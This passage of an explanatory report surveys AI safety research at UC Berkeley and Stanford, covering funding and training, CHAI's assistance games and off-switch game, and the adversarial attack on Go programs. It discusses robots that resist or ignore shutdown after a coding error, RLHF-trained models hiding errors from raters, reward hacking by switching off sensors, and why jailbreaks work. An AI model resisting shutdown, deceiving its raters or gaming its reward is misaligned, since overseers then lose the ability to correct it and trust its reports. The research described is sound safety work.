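# UC Berkeley and Stanford research groups in Bay Area AI safety

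## What the two universities are and what they could contribute

The University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University are the two large research universities of the San Francisco Bay Area. A large share of the people who work on AI safety are based in the region. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue what people intend. The Bay Area also has several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, based in London, has staff in Silicon Valley.

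Berkeley is a public university on the east side of the bay, in a city that also houses several independent safety institutes. Stanford is private and lies on the peninsula south of San Francisco, among the technology companies. Six units on the two campuses matter here:

- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has directed since 2016, works on machines that serve human preferences.
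- Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) is the university's main AI laboratory. CHAI is a separate group with affiliates at other universities, but several Berkeley professors belong to both.
- The Stanford Center for AI Safety, in the School of Engineering, studies how to verify and test autonomous systems. It is a different body from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.
- Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) funds research and advises policymakers.
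- Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) evaluates large models and the companies that develop them.
- The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a faculty and student program on risks to human survival.

"Safety" covers different worries on the two campuses. CHAI starts with machines that may one day outdo people at a wide range of tasks. People cannot predict how such a machine will reach its objective, so some of its solutions could do irreversible damage. Stanford's engineers start with cars, aircraft and hospitals that already contain learned components whose behavior is hard to reason about. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) lists the safety of large language models, including alignment, as one of five research areas. The two campuses' worries overlap, since Clark Barrett, one of the center's directors, writes on the Future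 of Life Institute's page *Clark Barrett* that existential risk is among the aspects of safety the center cares about.

### How a research group gets its people and its money

An American research group in computer science consists of a professor and the students and staff the professor can fund. At UC Berkeley, a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences normally takes five and a half to six years, according to the university. For most of that time, someone has to pay the student's tuition and salary. At Stanford, the funding usually comes through a research assistantship, which pays for 20 hours of work a week. According to Stanford Computer Science's *PhD* pages, a student can get one only if a faculty member requests it.

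This keeps groups small. According to UC Berkeley's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024), the computer science division has over 50 professors and about 225 graduate students, or four to five per professor. If nearly all of them are doctoral students, the average professor graduates fewer than one PhD a year, so a single professor who is enthusiastic about AI safety cannot train enough researchers for the field.

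New students at both universities spend much of their first year looking for a permanent advisor. Berkeley students try out research groups for two semesters and then declare a choice, and those who find no advisor cannot continue. Stanford students rotate through three groups, one per quarter. According to Stanford Computer Science, the professor and the department split the cost of the student's position during a rotation, and the permanent advisor then takes over the funding. A student interested in AI safety will have difficulty pursuing it unless a professor has both a place and money for that work.

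A professor's funding also affects what their students do. Stanford Computer Science warns students and faculty that professors may need students' help to meet the obligations attached to it. At Berkeley, an advisor who is short of money may recommend extra teaching or a summer internship, and the department has only limited funds to help. Outside fellowships, from the National Science Foundation (NSF) or companies such as Google and NVIDIA, make students less dependent on their advisor's funding, though at Stanford the advisor still supplements an NSF fellow's pay.

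The remaining members of the group are postdocs, who already hold a doctorate and usually stay for a few years. They need less teaching than students, and a professor can hire them to work on a subject they already know.

The conditions on the money depend on who gives it. Government agencies typically fund projects that professors propose in competition with others. In 2016 Russell had about $280,000 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and had applied to the NSF for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest private funder of AI safety, considered the NSF competition very tough and expected no decision until months after a January 2017 deadline. Rather than wait, it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI.

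Private grants of this kind can give a professor considerable freedom. Open Philanthropy published a list of topics the center might study but did not list any results it had to deliver. Later it recommended $200,000 for research by CHAI's students and postdocs, and then a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years to expand research and student training. Donors can also fund staff who are not on the university payroll. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, to hire engineers to work with CHAI. The drawback is dependence on very few donors. In 2016, Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who was likely to give the center substantial money soon.

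Private money can draw established professors as well as students into AI safety. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford, who became known for his work on air traffic control and unmanned aircraft, is now developing an automated framework for evaluating the safety of language models. Schmidt Sciences funds the project and describes it on its page *Mykel Kochenderfer*.

Companies fund university work mainly through sponsored research and membership programs. In sponsored research, one company typically pays one professor's laboratory the full cost of a project with a statement of work, a budget and a fixed term, according to Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliate Programs FAQs*. In return, the company usually gets an option to license the resulting intellectual property. In a membership program, several companies pay annual fees to a group of professors. The 2019 version of Stanford University's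 *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (1982) lets faculty choose the topics, requires open results and gives members no special rights to inventions.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety charges its members $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 a year. The two higher tiers include access to students for recruiting, and the highest lets a company engage with two research themes. The center advertises "direct influence on research direction" to companies, which is in tension with a university rule that professors choose the topics. In Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program* (2025), a company that pays $5 million a year gets a yearly fund of $1,155,000 to spend on research and other activities across Stanford that match its priorities. Berkeley also takes company money. Facebook AI (2019) announced its support for the BAIR Open Research Commons, which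 Amazon, Google, Samsung and Wave Computing also joined.

Companies probably favor research on problems in the products they sell, while donors who worry about human extinction probably favor research on long-range problems. The sponsor lists loosely fit this pattern. CHAI lists Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California technology center. Stanford's center also lists Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, along with DARPA, the NSF, Ford, Siemens and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics.

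### Three contributions and the evidence for them

Open Philanthropy said it hoped the 2016 grant would lead more people to work on AI safety "than otherwise would have" and allow researchers already committed to the subject to spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning. On this view, a university could supply researchers, academic legitimacy and links to mainstream machine learning.

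The obvious evidence on the researchers these universities contribute is where people go to work, but it needs a baseline because graduates of a leading AI laboratory have many choices. BAIR (2026) says its latest doctoral class is heading for faculty and postdoctoral posts, industry laboratories and startups, and names AI safety as one of seven fields in their work. Since a job at OpenAI or Anthropic does not make someone a safety researcher, one also has to look at the person's role and papers.

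Membership of a center is an even rougher guide. Both universities' centers list affiliates who work on other subjects, so counting everyone listed would overstate how many people work on loss of control. Of the 39 graduate students on the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page in October 2026, four work on positioning or navigation for the Moon and two give alignment as their topic. At Berkeley, CHAI's *Our People* page includes Emma Pierson, a computer scientist who mainly studies inequality and healthcare.

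Academic legitimacy means that researchers and officials outside the safety community treat the subject as a proper one to study. Evidence of it includes professors' signatures on public statements and citations from papers by people with no stake in the field. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, is the natural example. In 2016 Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on these risks. But a signature doesn't show that anyone else took the subject more seriously as a result, and a citation may come from an author who thinks the cited paper is wrong. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it gave even odds that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation in the field. Its own technical advisors were to judge that reputation, so the forecast is a weak test of opinion among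 skeptics.

Shared papers and appointments are evidence that people and ideas move between safety research and mainstream machine learning. At Berkeley the appointments overlap heavily. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher in both BAIR and CHAI, was also a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. Anca Dragan, another of CHAI's professors, helped found BAIR, and CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, runs BAIR's strategic outreach. Stanford's center also has ties through Azalia Mirhoseini, who worked at Anthropic on the reliability of its Claude models, and Marco Pavone, who holds a research post at NVIDIA. A paper that a safety researcher and a mainstream colleague wrote together is better evidence of exchange than these titles, which are easy to give out.

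### Selecting people and training them

The main difficulty in judging a university's contribution is that a student who arrives already committed to AI safety might have entered the field anyway. A list of alumni in safety jobs therefore does not show what the university did for them.

Suppose University A admits 20 doctoral students, 15 of them already committed to AI safety, and 14 of the 20 go on to safety jobs. If 12 of those 14 would have entered the field anyway, perhaps through a different university or an independent institute, A has added 2 researchers. University B admits 20 students with no prior interest in the subject, and only 5 take safety jobs. But just 1 of them would have done so otherwise, so B has added 4. B has therefore added twice as many researchers as A, even though far fewer of its alumni work in safety. In practice, nobody can observe how many graduates would have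 entered the field anyway.

Real departments both select people, as University A mostly did, and train them, as University B mostly did. Selection starts before the student arrives. Stanford tells applicants that they should ideally have an advisor in mind when they accept a place, and Pierson asks people who want to work with her to name her in their applications to Berkeley. Students can still change their minds during the first year. For example, a student who came for robotics can spend a few months in a group that works on something else.

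With postdocs, selection matters more than training. Before joining CHAI, Khanh Nguyen had worked on training text generators from human ratings, an approach developers now use widely to fine-tune language models. Michael Cohen came with an Oxford doctorate, and he studies when an advanced planning agent would escape human control. CHAI may well have helped both, but it did not have to introduce either to the problem.

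Selection can still be worth funding. A committed student who gets six years of salary and good supervision may do far better work than they would have done alone, and this was Open Philanthropy's second hope for CHAI. In the invented case, University A's 12 might be its main achievement, and a headcount would not show this. However, a committed student takes a place that might have gone to somebody the group could have won over.

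Some evidence helps separate the two, such as what students had written or which groups they had joined before they applied. A change of subject partway through a doctorate is a good sign of influence. Students' own accounts are also useful, though people tend to give their teachers too much credit in hindsight. The best comparison would be with applicants who received an offer and went elsewhere, but universities rarely publish those applicants' names.

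Even when influence is clear, it may not come from a single university. Ben Plaut earned his PhD at Stanford and now works on safety as a postdoc at Berkeley's CHAI. Russell also earned his PhD at Stanford, in 1986. Stanford could count both as alumni in AI safety, although Russell finished his degree thirty years before CHAI opened.

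## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

CHAI might not exist without a private grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), Russell did not plan to announce such a center without substantial new funding. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of his funding was already committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy recommended the launch grant of about $5.6 million in August 2016, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, paid it.

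Russell started with seven colleagues: Abbeel, Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley; Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell; and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. Most were known for work in other parts of AI, such as electronic markets (Wellman) and planning and automated reasoning (Selman). Their involvement gave the center some standing in mainstream AI from the start, though the list doesn't show how much time each professor spent on safety. In September 2026 it had ten professors. Halpern was no longer on it, Griffiths had moved to Princeton, and the newcomers included Pierson and Serina Chang, who studies human behavior and public health.

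Russell thought the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Its main funder never gave close to $7 million a year. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) dates the small supplement for students and postdocs to November 2019, and its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) dates the renewal of about $12 million to January 2021. Spread evenly over five years, the renewal comes to about $2.4 million a year, about a third of the annual spending Russell eventually expected.

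The three grants to the university total about $17.7 million. Open Philanthropy also recommended grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, including $705,000 over two years for machine learning researchers and other support. The largest of these, $1,126,160, was for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to manage it.

The center's five-year funding renewal began in January 2021 and ended in January 2026. It is unclear how much of that money is left or what has replaced it. The center took a new doctoral student in autumn 2025 and planned a large workshop for June 2026, so it evidently still has money.

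### Learning preferences from behavior

The center's main research idea, inverse reinforcement learning, is older than the center. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, a number that scores each situation, and the machine learns a policy, a rule for acting, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with somebody's behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it.

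Russell and Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, worked out the basic theory in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Suppose there are finitely many states and the learner knows how each action changes them. A reward then explains the observed policy if, in every state, the observed action leads to at least as much future reward as any alternative. These conditions form a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve easily.

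Too many rewards satisfy them. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell narrowed the choice by favoring small rewards that make the observed action beat the next-best one by a wide margin. This convention is sensible, but nothing in the observed behavior supports it. Researchers were still studying the problem two decades later. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) lists a paper by Russell, Joar Skalse, Adam Gleave and others on how far data can determine a reward.

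Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Ng had by then moved to Stanford, where Abbeel was his student. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For a car, the features might include its lane and whether it has hit anything. A policy's total expected reward is then w · μ, where μ is the expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner's μ is within ε of the expert's and w has length at most 1, the two policies' expected rewards differ by at most ε for any such w. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the expert without identifying the expert's reward function.

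Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator, where their program learned several driving styles. Abbeel's later apprenticeship methods enabled helicopters to perform maneuvers that, according to CHAI, only exceptional human pilots can fly. In 2008 he joined the faculty at Berkeley, where the idea had begun eight years earlier before work on it continued at Stanford.

Copying an expert is different from helping someone. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning should conclude that the person values coffee, not start drinking coffee itself. A person who knows the robot is watching can also teach it more by showing it things than by acting as usual.

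Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan built both points into *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now usually call their model an assistance game. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these parts:

- a set of states S, a set of actions for each player, and a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that gives the probability of the next state;
- a set Θ of possible preferences, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive;
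- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the first state and the preferences, and a discount factor γ for later rewards.

Only the human knows the preferences θ. Both the human and the robot try to maximize the same discounted total reward, so the robot has to serve preferences that it can only infer. When the human takes an action a_H, the robot can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, under which the probability of θ after seeing a_H is proportional to its earlier probability times the chance that a person with preferences θ would have taken that action.

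Hadfield-Menell and his advisors showed that the game reduces to a problem with a single decision maker and hidden information, for which algorithms already existed. The robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. They also showed that the human often does better by teaching than by acting as an expert would alone. For example, if a person likes two spots on a map but walks straight to the nearer one, the robot learns about only that spot. A detour past both would teach the robot about both, so it could be more useful afterward.

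According to CHAI, earlier solutions treated both players as perfectly rational and able to coordinate in advance. Jaime Fernández Fisac and other members of the center later modeled the players more realistically, as a person who tries to teach and a robot that takes the teaching into account. Their results suggested that such robots collaborate better.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a robot treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of the reward the designer meant. If the designer had only grass and dirt in mind and the robot comes across lava, the written reward carries no information about lava, so a cautious robot goes around it.

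All of this depends on the robot's model of how people act. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, argues that a robot can't work out what people want just by watching them, even if it favors simple explanations. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at losing, and the moves fit both explanations. The robot therefore needs some assumptions about people that it cannot get from observation. This is a serious problem for a machine meant to learn human values from scratch, but less so for a robot whose designers already know a good deal about its users.

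### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it usually can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell asked whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

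- It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average value of U under its beliefs.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by announcing its plan and leaving the switch alone. A rational human lets it go ahead if U is positive and switches it off otherwise, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. The same holds for the averages, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

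For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. If the robot defers, the human blocks the action when U is −15, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The gain of 4.5 equals the expected harm that the human prevents, 0.3 × 15.

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 7(1 − e) − 4.5e = 7 − 11.5e. This exceeds 2.5 only when e is below 4.5/11.5, or about 0.39, so in this example the robot does better to leave the switch alone even if the human is fairly careless.

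The tolerance shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident, even if the stakes stay the same:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 39% |
| 0.90 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring to the human, and loses something if the human ever makes a mistake. The result therefore gives designers a reason to keep robots uncertain, though it does not by itself make a robot safe to switch off.

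Ryan Carey, then a researcher in Berkeley, developed this point in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). The proof assumes that the robot's starting beliefs are reasonable and that its set of possible preferences includes the true ones. Carey built examples in which a programming error breaks one of these assumptions and the robot then ignores an order to shut down.

To illustrate the danger with the numbers above, suppose the true probability that the action is good is 0.7, but a mistake in the code makes the robot believe it is 0.99. Suppose also that the human errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.75 and deferring about 8.9, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2.5 and deferring 5.85. An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, but here the mistake disables it. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on something much smaller than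 the robot's entire set of beliefs, such as one module that engineers can check.

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and three of the center's other researchers found that when people are imperfect, a robot that works out what they want can serve them better than one that follows every order exactly. This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something people care about. Milli and her colleagues therefore studied how a robot might notice that its model is wrong, and suggested that it err on the side of obedience. This helps with errors that show up in people's orders, but a robot could still miss an error that makes no difference until the stakes are high.

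Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent group in Berkeley, raised a related objection that he called the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. A very capable robot could learn what it needs in other ways, such as by observing people for a long time. Once it has learned everything the human could tell it, it gains nothing by asking, even if it is still uncertain. It would then act on its best estimate and might resist anyone who tried to stop it. If the human's true preferences were never among the possibilities it considered, its best estimate would be wrong, and more observation wouldn't correct it.

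Russell answers in *Human Compatible* (2019) that designers should start the machine with a very wide range of possible preferences, so that it never rules out the true ones. Another defense is that a machine that has learned what people want does them no harm by ignoring a mistaken order. The two sides disagree mainly about what the switch is for. Russell's answer is a good one if the switch is a way for people to pass on information. But if it is insurance against errors by the machine's builders, it has to work even when they chose the wrong range of preferences, and the off-switch result doesn't guarantee that.

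### AssistanceZero and language models

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings, because keeping track of every possible goal takes too much computation. Cassidy Laidlaw, a doctoral student at CHAI, and colleagues including Russell and Dragan addressed this problem in *AssistanceZero* (2025). They set the game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. An assistant has to help a human build a particular building without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, too many for the assistant to list with a probability for each.

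The method adapts AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero uses a neural network to guide a search through possible future moves. It is given the rules for winning, but the Minecraft assistant isn't given the human's goal. Laidlaw's team therefore also trained the network to predict the human's next action and the reward for each move, based on what had happened so far. The search could then account for uncertainty about the goal when choosing an action. If the human had laid one row of a wall, for example, the assistant could continue with the parts that most plausible buildings shared.

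AssistanceZero did better than both standard reinforcement learning methods that don't plan ahead and an assistant trained to imitate people. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a larger scale. But a block in Minecraft is either right or wrong, and the player's goal stays fixed during the game. It is much harder to model a person who asks for legal advice and isn't sure what they want. The experiment also didn't test whether a powerful assistant would let people switch it off.

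Laidlaw's team presented assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fine-tune language models. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score well with that network. Like inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF learns a reward from people instead of having a programmer write one. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out the modern form of RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

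In the usual version of RLHF, however, the language model is trained to maximize the learned reward and has no built-in incentive to ask questions when that reward is in doubt. It can also score well by looking good to the rater. Scott Emmons, who did his doctorate under Russell, helped show that RLHF can lead to deception when the AI sees more than the human does. For instance, a coding assistant might hide an error message if showing it would lower the rater's score.

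No frontier lab is publicly known to train its main models by solving assistance games. Assistance games have so far influenced language models indirectly, through criticism of RLHF and attempts to repair it. In one such attempt, Henry Papadatos, a visiting master's student, and Rachel Freedman, a doctoral student, tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They added a penalty based on a linear probe, a simple detector that reads a network's internal activity. CHAI reports that the method reduced sycophancy and could be applied to other behavior that RLHF doesn't discourage enough.

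The basic assistance game also has only one human, while a language model serves millions of people who disagree. Freedman and Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who studies voting, helped write a paper that proposed using social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, to combine conflicting feedback.

Other recent work at the center returns to the question of when a machine should defer. Khanh Nguyen, Ben Plaut, Tu Trinh and Mohamad Danesh built test environments in which a program must decide when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert. They also studied whether such help can prevent goal misgeneralization, in which a program learns a goal that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere. CHAI reports that the answer was "mostly yes," although the methods still had substantial weaknesses. This work has a more modest aim than the off-switch game, but researchers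 can test this approach on existing systems.

### The attack on superhuman Go programs

In the center's best-known experiment, which has little to do with assistance games, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. They used an approach Gleave had demonstrated as a doctoral student, in which a program makes its opponent fail by behaving in a way that looks almost random. They published the result as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

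The researchers trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, which let it search for positions that KataGo handled badly. An early version won on a technicality in the computer scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too soon, and Go players were not impressed. The later version won by capturing stones. It let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the ring.

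The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go in general. Its strategy also worked against other strong Go programs that it had never played. People could learn the strategy too, and Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked Go bot without computer help during play.

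Later defenses have helped only partly. Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine, Wang and Gleave, tested three in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring position to its training. Tseng's team trained two other versions, one through repeated rounds of attack and defense and one with a different kind of neural network. Some of these programs could resist the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat the three in 91%, 81% and 78% of games, respectively. Most of the reliable new attacks were still variations on the ring.

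Russell used the result to argue that a system that seems to work may still fail badly, and that designers should aim for systems they can prove safe. The experiment strongly supports the first claim, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce such proofs for a system as complicated as a language model. The paper is also a good example of exchange between the center and mainstream machine learning, since Sergey Levine, a prominent Berkeley robotics researcher, co-wrote it and it appeared at one of the field's main conferences.

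### Interns, workshops and the center's size

CHAI has also brought in many people who never enrolled at Berkeley. It took its first group of interns in 2017. Interns work on a project with a mentor and, according to CHAI, join the weekly seminars and the annual workshop. The program is open to software engineers and researchers from other fields as well as students. In *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, CHAI offered $5,000 a month for work in Berkeley or $3,500 for remote work, typically for 12 to 16 weeks, and said that most projects led to a workshop paper with the intern as first author. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years, again through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for interns' stipends, software and computing.

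An internship costs far less than a doctoral place and lets the center and a possible student try each other out. At least three of the doctoral students on the center's list in September 2026 (Erik Jenner, Michelle Li and Johannes Treutlein) had been interns there first. Jenner already wanted to work on making AI go well before his internship, so in his case the center probably selected someone already committed to the subject. But an internship could also persuade a software engineer who had never done safety research to take it up.

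The workshops serve more senior people. In October 2022 the center held its first government-funded workshop, with money from the National Science Foundation, to draw up a research agenda for AI systems that people can prove safe and beneficial. Russell counted 51 attendees over three days in Berkeley. They included people from industry, government, defense and law, as well as specialists in programming languages, control theory and safety engineering, some of whom probably had little other contact with AI safety.

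The center's own annual workshop is larger. CHAI planned to invite about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to the tenth, on June 4–7, 2026, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. According to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), the discussions were to follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it. The call for posters listed assistance games alongside interpretability, formal verification, guardrails for language models and AI governance. Anyone whose poster was accepted got a place, even without knowing the organizers.

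Such meetings are one way the center tries to reach the rest of the field. CHAI's *Our Research* describes joint papers with other AI groups as "key to integrating our perspectives into mainstream AI research." The number of invitations is only weak evidence that this outreach works, because many guests may already agree with the center, but the Go paper is stronger evidence.

CHAI's exact current size is hard to determine. Its latest annual report covers the year to April 2023, in which its students published 32 papers, four students finished their doctorates, and the center gained three postdocs and two graduate students. In September 2026, CHAI's web page listed 20 doctoral students, one master's student, seven research fellows, 13 interns and 30 affiliates. Parts of the page were badly out of date, though, with one entry still announcing a professor's move to Princeton in July 2018.

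Seven of the 20 doctoral students started in 2019 or 2020 and would normally have finished by the end of summer 2026, so the current number may be closer to 13. Four of the listed students started in 2022, two in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025. The center may therefore be shrinking, although some newer students may be missing from the page. Although the center lists many faculty members, it still depends heavily on Russell to train its researchers. He advised or co-advised at least 11 of the 20 doctoral students, and at least five of the seven research fellows worked with him.

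## Safety research by other Berkeley AI faculty

Berkeley professors outside CHAI, or only partly affiliated with it, have mostly approached safety as a set of problems in ordinary machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, was an early model for this approach. It appeared in June 2016, two months before Open Philanthropy recommended CHAI's launch grant.

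Four of the paper's six authors worked in industry: Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, a Google research group, and John Schulman at OpenAI. The other two were doctoral students, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Schulman had also studied at Berkeley, under Abbeel.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The paper is about accidents, in which designers have one goal in mind and the system they build does something harmful and unexpected. The authors illustrate five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

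- **Side effects:** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** The robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** The robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it must never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
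- **Distributional shift:** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The vase example shows why careful programming isn't enough to avoid these problems. The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but an office contains too many fragile things to list. A general penalty for any change to the room doesn't work either, because the robot would then try to stop people from changing the room. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box, since it might drop the box if it suddenly stopped. They also mention CHAI's assistance games as a possible approach, though they thought practical versions were a long way off.

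Researchers could work on these problems without taking a view on human extinction. Amodei and his co-authors wrote in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that such scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. A robot that breaks vases, for example, is a problem for anyone who sells robots. The paper also proposed experiments that researchers could start immediately.

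Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable literature when the list appeared, so some researchers were already working on problems it included. At Berkeley, Sergey Levine studies robots that learn from experience, and Trevor Darrell had long studied how image recognition systems perform on pictures unlike those in their training data. Neither had to change fields to work on a safety problem. Levine later helped write the paper on attacks against Go programs.

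This approach favors failures that researchers can already produce. A system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction would be much harder to study this way.

Later safety researchers found the list useful. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the article a "landmark paper," and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses its categories, alongside a newer survey of unsolved problems by Dan Hendrycks and others. Both works are about AI risks, though, so they are weaker evidence that the paper reached people with no interest in safety.

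### MMLU

By 2020 Steinhardt was at Berkeley, where he and the computer security researcher Dawn Song advised Hendrycks, who later co-founded the Center for AI Safety. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that researchers usually call MMLU. Hendrycks, Song and Steinhardt were among the paper's seven authors, four of whom were at Berkeley.

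At the time, language models were beating older tests within about a year of the tests' release, even though the models were plainly far from human ability in general. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted a test that would stay difficult for longer. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and mathematics, from free online sources such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would get 25% right.

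Paid workers without special training scored 34.5%. The paper estimates that experts would score about 89.8%, based on the scores of the top 5% of test takers for exams that published them and educated guesses for the rest.

The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance, scoring about 26% or less. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 43.9%. Its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. It could reproduce the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3.

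The paper's link to safety is fairly loose. GPT-3 did badly on questions about law and morality, which the paper describes as a concern because future models would need to know what is legal and ethical. GPT-3's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. The two differed by as much as 24 percentage points in some subjects, and a user can't tell when to check the answers of such a model. But most of MMLU measures general knowledge and reasoning, and a high score doesn't mean a model will act on what it knows about ethics.

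The best models now score about as well as the hypothetical experts in the MMLU paper, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between those models. Hendrycks, Song, Steinhardt and others also built MATH, a test of mathematical problem solving, in 2021.

### Why safety training fails

Companies train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. By 2023 people had found many jailbreaks by trial and error. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why they worked.

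One reason jailbreaks work is that a model's training objectives compete. Developers want a model to follow instructions and to be safe, and they penalize it for refusing harmless requests. These aims usually agree, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, so that to be safe the model has to refuse something that other parts of its training strongly encourage.

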